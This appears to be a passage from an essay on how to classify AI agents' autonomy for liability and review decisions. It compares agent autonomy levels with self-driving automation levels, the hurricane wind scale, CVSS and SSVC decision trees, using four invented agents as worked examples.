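Laws and contracts need thresholds, and people must be able to tell which side of them they are on. *Levels of Autonomy*, a workshop paper at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, proposed using levels to help decide who is liable for harm that AI agents cause. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for interface, a European think tank.

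Their model is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Under a 2024 act, the company behind the driving system is responsible for offences arising from how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat keeps other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts.

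These laws assign responsibility according to control, so Soder and colleagues suggest that users should bear most of the liability for agents at the lower of their five levels, and that developers should bear more of it at the higher levels. Developers would then have a reason to add approval steps for financial transactions, because these would keep an agent at level 3 or 4, where developers would face less liability than at level 5. At level 5, lawmakers might consider strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

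The principle is sensible, but these levels don't apply it very precisely. The brief's summary says that responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, while the main text leaves it mostly with users up to level 3. The levels also combine how general an agent's work is, who controls the agent and what it can access. The hypothetical payments agent does one narrow job in one system but pays without asking anyone, so it doesn't clearly belong at any level. Since the argument about liability is about control, a scale of control alone would be more useful to courts. This supports the defender's view that a scale should answer a single question.

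British law uses something even simpler than a five-level scale to assign blame for bad driving, which depends mainly on whether the car was driving itself at the time. But regulators must first authorise such cars, and Soder and colleagues note that AI agents had no comparable system. They add that users who escaped all liability at level 5 might deploy agents carelessly, so they want both users and developers to keep some responsibility. Self-driving cars weren't yet in use on British roads when they wrote, so there was little evidence of how well the law worked.

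### The driver's job at Level 2

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) think the levels of driving automation have already contributed to deaths. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and must take over immediately if something goes wrong. Five fatal Tesla crashes happened at this level. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone whose teammate has all the instructions for an assignment. That person may have to finish the work without warning and will get all the blame if it fails.

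Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine well for long, so Canellas and Haga consider such crashes foreseeable. They think levels encourage designers to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, without asking whether anyone can do it. The same could happen with AI agents, and Feng and colleagues worry that users at their level 4 will approve actions without much thought.

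A defender can answer that the driving standard describes Level 2 without recommending it, since SAE states that its levels are not a specification and impose no requirements. The definition is explicit that the driver must supervise at all times, which makes the problem easier to see. A regulator could ban this arrangement by naming Level 2.

Canellas and Haga also cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with such features. Drivers' willingness to look away from the road or do other things suggested that some didn't realise they had to stay attentive. But the survey doesn't show that the levels caused this misunderstanding. Canellas and Haga complain that companies sell drivers the fantasy of being a passenger, and this marketing seems at least as likely a cause.

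Canellas and Haga point out that, under the standard, manufacturers assign the levels according to what they intend a feature to do, and nobody has to measure them. This objection is harder for a defender of the scale to answer, because a legal line is of little use if the company it binds decides which side its product is on. Certificates from an outside body would help, once that body had a better test.

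### A shared vocabulary

The driving levels are popular despite these faults, partly because so many people know them. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, says carmakers, regulators, insurers and consumers share an understanding of what "Level 2" means. Reavis, the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants companies to be able to describe their agents to boards and insurers just as easily. Reavis proposes six levels, most of them tied to a decision about who must agree before a company uses the agent.

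| Level | What people do | Who might have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perform every action themselves | Not specified |
| 1 | Approve each action | The business owner |
| 2 | Approve a plan, which the agent then carries out | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Set boundaries and deal with cases outside them | A formal review board |
| 4 | Watch for problems and step in | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
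| 5 | Give only strategic oversight | Nobody, because companies shouldn't use such agents yet |

Reavis would also review agents more often at higher levels, perhaps once a year at Level 1 and every week at Level 4. A manager can remember a scheme like this, and anyone who wants to give an agent more autonomy has to persuade someone more senior. A five-part profile wouldn't require that more senior approval without further rules.

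However, the levels don't always match how much an agent is free to do. An agent that may approve expenses of up to $1,000 is at Level 3, so it goes to the review board. One that rewrites a company's whole codebase after a person approves its plan is at Level 2, so it goes only to a manager and the security team. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk and that capability "matters enormously". The proposal leaves open whether three levels would be enough and whether an agent needs different levels for different actions. Reavis offers it for discussion and gives no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

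An imperfect vocabulary can still be useful if everyone shares it, but at present people use different scales. An agent at Level 3 on Reavis's scale acts alone until it reaches a boundary, while one at level 3 on the ladder of user roles keeps consulting its user. An insurer with two customers who both report "level 3" could therefore be covering very different agents. This is a good reason to settle on one scale, but it gives little help in choosing which one.

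### The hurricane scale

Hurricane forecasters have used a simple scale, the Saffir-Simpson scale, since the 1970s. It now rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by maximum sustained wind speed alone. But most direct deaths from hurricanes happen in water. In *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater*, Brennan, Brown and Pope compare the causes of direct deaths in the United States in two periods.

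| Cause | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |

Flooding from rain caused 36% of direct deaths from Atlantic tropical cyclones in the mainland United States from 1963 to 2024, and storm surge caused 33%, according to *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026).

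Early versions of the Saffir-Simpson scale included storm surge. The National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021) explains that forecasters removed it because it didn't reliably follow the category. Hurricane Ike in 2008 was a Category 2 storm with a surge of about 20 feet, while Hurricane Charley in 2004 was a Category 4 storm with a surge of only about 7 feet. Surge also depends on a storm's size and the shape of the coast. Forecasters chose a scale that measures one thing properly, just as ALFUS uses "level of autonomy" only for human independence.

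They then had to warn people about water in other ways. The US weather service introduced maps of expected surge in 2014 and a separate surge warning in 2017. Surge caused a much smaller share of deaths in the later period, but the warnings may not be the reason. Muller and colleagues found that surge deaths are concentrated in a small number of storms, and the earlier period includes Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,800 people in 2005. In 2022, surge from Hurricane Ian still killed 41 people in Florida.

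Michael Brennan, who later became the centre's director, defended the scale to National Geographic as "a great way to provide shorthand wind risk." People also use it to set clear rules that they can follow without studying a forecast. After Hurricanes Laura and Sally in 2020, researchers asked residents how they had decided whether to leave. Some said they usually evacuate only for Category 3 and above, according to *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025).

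The same rule misled people about Sally, a Category 2 storm that brought around 30 inches of rain. Many residents said the rain surprised them. A company that reviewed only agents at level 3 and above would have an equally clear rule, but it could overlook the risk from a coding assistant that asks before every change and can read every customer's address.

People also misjudge the distance between categories. The National Hurricane Center estimates that damage rises about fourfold with each category, so a Category 4 storm would typically do 64 times as much damage as a Category 1 storm. Mol and colleagues report from earlier research that most people think the potential for damage rises in equal steps.

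### Do fuller warnings work better?

Mol and colleagues tested an alternative hurricane scale on 4,000 residents of US coastal states. Each participant read warnings about ten imaginary hurricanes. One group saw the usual wind category, and the other saw separate categories for wind, surge and rain, plus an overall category that is never lower than the highest of the three. Both groups also saw the expected wind speed, surge height and rainfall. One storm, modelled on Katrina, was a 3 on the usual scale but a 5 on the new one because of its surge.

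The participants with separate ratings identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 out of ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the other group. Both scores are low, partly because the researchers accepted only one answer even when two hazards were equally severe. With more flexible scoring, the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5, and the group with separate ratings still did better.

The effect on decisions was smaller and less consistent. Participants rated their likelihood of evacuating on a scale of 1 to 5. For the four storms that ranked at least two categories higher on the new scale, the average was 4.3 with the new warnings and 4.1 with the old ones. For the two storms with the same overall category on both scales, the new warnings lowered the average from 3.1 to 2.7. Mol and colleagues suggest that people may find a given depth of water less frightening when it is labeled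 only Category 1 or 2. This could prevent needless evacuations, but one of those two storms was a Category 3, the level at which many people decide to leave.

More detail didn't always help, either. Participants who clicked for further information were slightly worse at identifying the main hazard. People who were already unsure had more reason to look for it, so the information probably didn't confuse them.

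The experiment is good evidence that a single category can hide which danger matters, even when the same message includes the facts the category leaves out. It is weaker evidence about what people would do, because the storms were imaginary and the participants only reported their intentions. It also doesn't show how professional reviewers would handle AI agents, since they should have more time and training than a family reading a storm warning.

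In June 2026, WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026) still described the new scale as a proposal. Familiarity makes the old one harder to replace. Little reports on the History channel's website that some meteorologists think a change might confuse people. No scale for AI agents is nearly as familiar yet, so replacing a poor one would be much easier now than after insurers and courts have come to rely on it.

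## Can a scale and a profile be used together?

The experimental hurricane warnings gave residents an overall category and a separate one for each hazard. A company could do the same with its agents, keeping a level for quick decisions and a profile for anyone who needs to know more. People who report software security flaws have long done something similar, publishing a single score together with the ratings it is based on.

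We can use the four invented agents to see what each way of combining a scale and a profile would change. Suppose a company adds up each agent's five ratings and converts the total to a level: 0 to 3 is level 1, 4 to 6 is level 2, and so on, up to 13 to 15 for level 5. Adding up the ratings has known faults, but it is easy to follow. The operations agent is at level 4, the web researcher at level 3, and the payments agent and the coding assistant at level 2. The company requires agents at level 3 or above to pass a safety review before anyone uses them.

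### Publishing the profile beside the level

The simplest combination is to print the ratings after the level, much as the clinical scheme joins its levels to descriptors. The payments agent is then listed as "level 2 (1, 3, 1, 0, 1)" and the coding assistant as "level 2 (3, 1, 1, 1, 0)". A careful reader can see that the first makes payments without asking and the second has open network access. But the review rule depends only on the level, so the company still reviews the operations agent and the web researcher but not the payments agent or the coding assistant.

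The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies and governments use to rate software flaws, combines a profile with a scale. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether the attacker can be anywhere on the network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The eight ratings form a profile, called a "vector string", and a formula converts them to a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

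The formula assigns a fixed number to each rating. If a flaw does some harm but only within the vulnerable component, its score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. High harm counts as 0.56, low harm as 0.22 and no harm as 0. Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit without an account or a user's help, which makes the last four numbers 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. If the flaw exposes all of a server's data and does nothing else, it scores 7.5. If it lets an attacker crash the server but not read anything, it also scores 7.5. A clinic that stores patient records and a railway that runs signals would probably fix these flaws in different orders, and they would need the string to tell them apart.

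### Criticism of the formula and its use

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised the system in a 2018 paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. They objected that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified", according to the summary by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They also objected that companies treat the base score as a measure of risk when it measures only severity. It leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and how much a company depends on the affected system.

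Art Manion, one of the paper's co-authors, complained in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that the equation fixes the weights, so users can't apply their own priorities. A follow-up, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), added that the system failed to account for context or for danger to human life, such as from a flaw in a medical device.

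The arithmetic of CVSS has held up better than its critics expected. NIST (2022) compared the version 3 formula with the expert opinion of its maintainers and found a close but imperfect match. That doesn't answer the complaint about risk, which the system's own supporters share. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, which publishes scores for known flaws, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

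### Do organisations use the string or the number?

Companies can adapt a base score with two optional sets of metrics, one for threats that change over time and one for their own systems. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who rate flaws how their workplaces used the score, and published the answers with the study as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*.

| Answer | People | Share |
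|---|---|---|
| Workplace uses the base score without adapting it | 108 | 55% |
| Workplace adapts it with one or both optional sets | 65 | 33% |
| Base score should be used without adapting it | 52 | 27% |
| Workplace uses CVSS to assess risk | 110 | 56% |

The number of people whose workplace used the unadapted score was about twice the number who thought this was right. Using the unadapted score can change a company's priorities considerably. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a guide for practitioners, about 55% of flaws are rated high or critical on the base score alone, compared with about 35% when threat data is included.

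This is indirect evidence that people ignore the detail given alongside a number. The survey asked about the optional metrics, and some people who never adapt a score may still read the eight ratings in the string. People may also skip the optional metrics because the base score is free, while their company has to collect the information for the rest. The respondents were also volunteers who rate flaws themselves, and people who only receive the scores may look at the details even less.

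Rules based only on the number give people another reason to ignore the string. According to FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in its security standard in 2007, and merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A merchant with two flaws scoring 7.5 had to deal with both, whatever their strings contained.

A published number can also take precedence over the judgment of people who know the details. The security team for curl, a program for transferring data, rated one of its flaws low because an attack needed unusual circumstances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave the flaw a score of 9.1, according to *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), an angry post by curl's maintainer. The maintainer spent part of a Sunday asking CISA to lower it.

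Companies that publish an autonomy level beside a profile should probably expect something similar. If budgets, reviews and contracts depend on the level, busy people will learn the level and stop reading the five ratings. The profile would still help someone investigating an accident, but only after the company had made the decisions the profile was meant to inform.

### What version 4.0 changed

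In *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), FIRST tried to discourage reliance on the base score. Each score should carry a label showing which metrics went into it. CVSS-B means base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE means the score also includes threats and the local environment. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish its vector string, which lists the value assigned to each metric.

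Version 4.0 also dropped the scope metric. Wunder and colleagues had found that people split roughly 60 to 40 on it for each of the five flaws chosen to test it, and that their agreement was barely better than chance. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems.

FIRST also dropped the old formula. It sorted about 15 million possible strings into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare examples from them. It then ranked the groups from the experts' answers and spread the ranking over the scale from 0 to 10, with small adjustments within each group, so the resulting score is closer to a committee's ranking than to a measurement.

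These changes make the number easier to interpret, but they don't make anyone read more than the number. FIRST acknowledges that providers such as the NVD typically supply only the base score. Root Evidence (2025), a security company, argues that the number "took on a life of its own" and proposes a more drastic change, in which calculators produce no score until someone has entered the context. A company could similarly leave an agent's level blank until someone has recorded which credentials it holds. The drawback is that a vendor would have no level to publish for customers whose systems it has never seen.

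### Ratings that trigger controls

A company can keep its levels and add rules that apply whatever the level. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that a company can use supplemental metrics, which never change a flaw's score, to send flaws that endanger people through a separate process. A hospital could then prioritize a flaw in an infusion pump even if its score is modest.

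Suppose the company adds two triggers for the four agents. An agent with a 3 for permissions gets a limit on how much it can pay or delete before a person checks. An agent with a 3 for action scope may connect only to approved network addresses. The payments agent gets a spending limit and the coding assistant gets network restrictions, although both are still at level 2. The operations agent gets a limit on deletions as well as its review. Nothing changes for the web researcher.

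Using each agent's highest rating as its score put all four in the top group. Triggers avoid this because each high rating leads to a suitable control, and the company can decide that some high ratings need no control. For example, the web researcher has a 3 for its check-in interval, but it can only browse and take notes, so it may not need an extra control to run all night.

Triggers, like levels, give owners a threshold to stay below. An owner who dislikes spending limits could add one exception to the payments agent's permissions and call the rating a 2. Triggers based on facts, such as "can send money without approval", would be harder to avoid than triggers based on ratings.

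### Replacing the score with a decision tree

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback et al., 2019) introduced the Carnegie Mellon critics' alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, whether they could automate the attack, and how badly it could affect the organisation's work or the public. Each combination of answers leads to an action. In CISA's tree, the actions are Track, Track*, Attend and Act, which range from nothing immediate to an urgent response (Radical Notion, *What is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?*).

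These four actions still form an ordinal scale, but one that ranks how urgently people should respond. As with the car industry's Action Priority tables, anyone who disagrees with a result can object to a particular branch.

A tree for deciding when to review an agent's set-up could have three questions:

- Does the agent have a 3 for permissions? If not, go to the last question.
- Does it run for more than an hour between check-ins? If so, review it before its next run. If not, review it this month.
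- Does it have a 3 for action scope? If so, review it this quarter. If not, review it this year.

Raising any of an agent's ratings never makes its review less urgent, so the tree is consistent with dominance. The next table compares the tree with the other methods.

| Agent | Level with profile beside it | Level with triggers | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent (level 4) | Safety review | Safety review and a limit on deletions | Review before its next run |
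| Web researcher (level 3) | Safety review | Safety review | Review this year |
| Payments agent (level 2) | No review | Spending limit | Review this month |
| Coding assistant (level 2) | No review | Network restrictions | Review this quarter |

The web researcher drops from second place to last. Its long runs helped raise its level, but in the tree, a long run is urgent only if the agent can also act without approval. This fits the earlier estimate that the payments agent's mistakes cost about 100 times as much between reviews as the web researcher's.

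The tree ignores goal latitude and fallback responsibility. Someone who thinks an agent with loose instructions needs an early review would want to add a question, and each new question makes the tree longer. The tree also depends on accurate answers, as CVSS does. When 59 of Wunder and colleagues' participants used CVSS to rate two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band. A tree with fewer and plainer questions might do better, but that needs testing.

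*What's New in SSVC* lists NTT DATA and Yahoo as users outside the institute that created SSVC, and reports that CISA uses it at scale. This is good evidence that large organisations can work without a score. It doesn't show that they suffer fewer attacks than organisations that rank flaws by CVSS. Showing that would require comparing similar companies.

### Different scales for different decisions

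Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in the second version of *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, describe different SSVC trees for different stakeholders, since a company that writes software makes different choices from one that installs it. Even one organisation may need several trees. The institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, handles reports of new flaws, and its *What is SSVC?* describes one tree for triage and another for publication. The triage tree can lead the centre to decline a report, track it or coordinate a response, and the publication tree covers what to make public.

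A company could treat its agents the same way and have no overall level at all.

| Decision | Rating used | Order of the agents, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly to limit payments and deletions | Permissions | Operations and payments (3), web and coding (1) |
| How tightly to restrict network access | Action scope | Coding (3), operations (2), web and payments (1) |
| How carefully to check that the agent pursued something useful | Goal latitude | Web (2), operations and coding (1), payments (0) |

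Every agent comes first or joint first on one of these scales. The payments agent is joint first for limits but last for the check on its goals, because nobody needs to ask whether paying a matching invoice was a sensible goal. There is no summary of the scales, so people can't rely on one and ignore the detail.

Even with separate scales, insurers, boards and customers will still ask for one number. Separate scales also don't show a manager with 50 agents where to start, though a decision tree for that one choice could. For a company that already has levels in its policies and contracts, adding triggers is probably the easiest improvement because it doesn't require renegotiating anything.

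### A fixed flaw and a changing agent

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular version of a program and stays the same until someone fixes it, but an agent's owner can change its profile in a minute. If the programmer turns off approval prompts for the coding assistant, its permissions rise from 1 to 3 and its level from 2 to 3. It should then get a safety review and a limit on deletions, but a profile printed last week would show neither.

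The danger from a flaw that doesn't change still depends on its surroundings, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw with a base score of 9.3 falls to 1.0 on a system with a firewall and several other protections, and to 0.1 if there is also no reported exploit. Relying on the base score is much like relying on a product's usual autonomy level without checking how the customer set it up.

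Agents' ratings may even be easier to keep up to date. The NVD has no access to its readers' networks, but a company can read most of its own agents' settings, so software could recalculate the ratings for action scope and permissions at the start of each session. Triggers could then take effect as soon as a setting changed. A person would still have to rate goal latitude and fallback responsibility.

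The number of items to review also differs. More than 25,000 software flaws became public in 2022, and over half had high or critical base scores, according to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management*. A list that long gives security teams a strong reason to sort by one number. A company with 50 agents has much less to read, so its reviewers might use the profiles even if no rule required it. With thousands of agents, they would have the same reason to sort by one number as the security teams.
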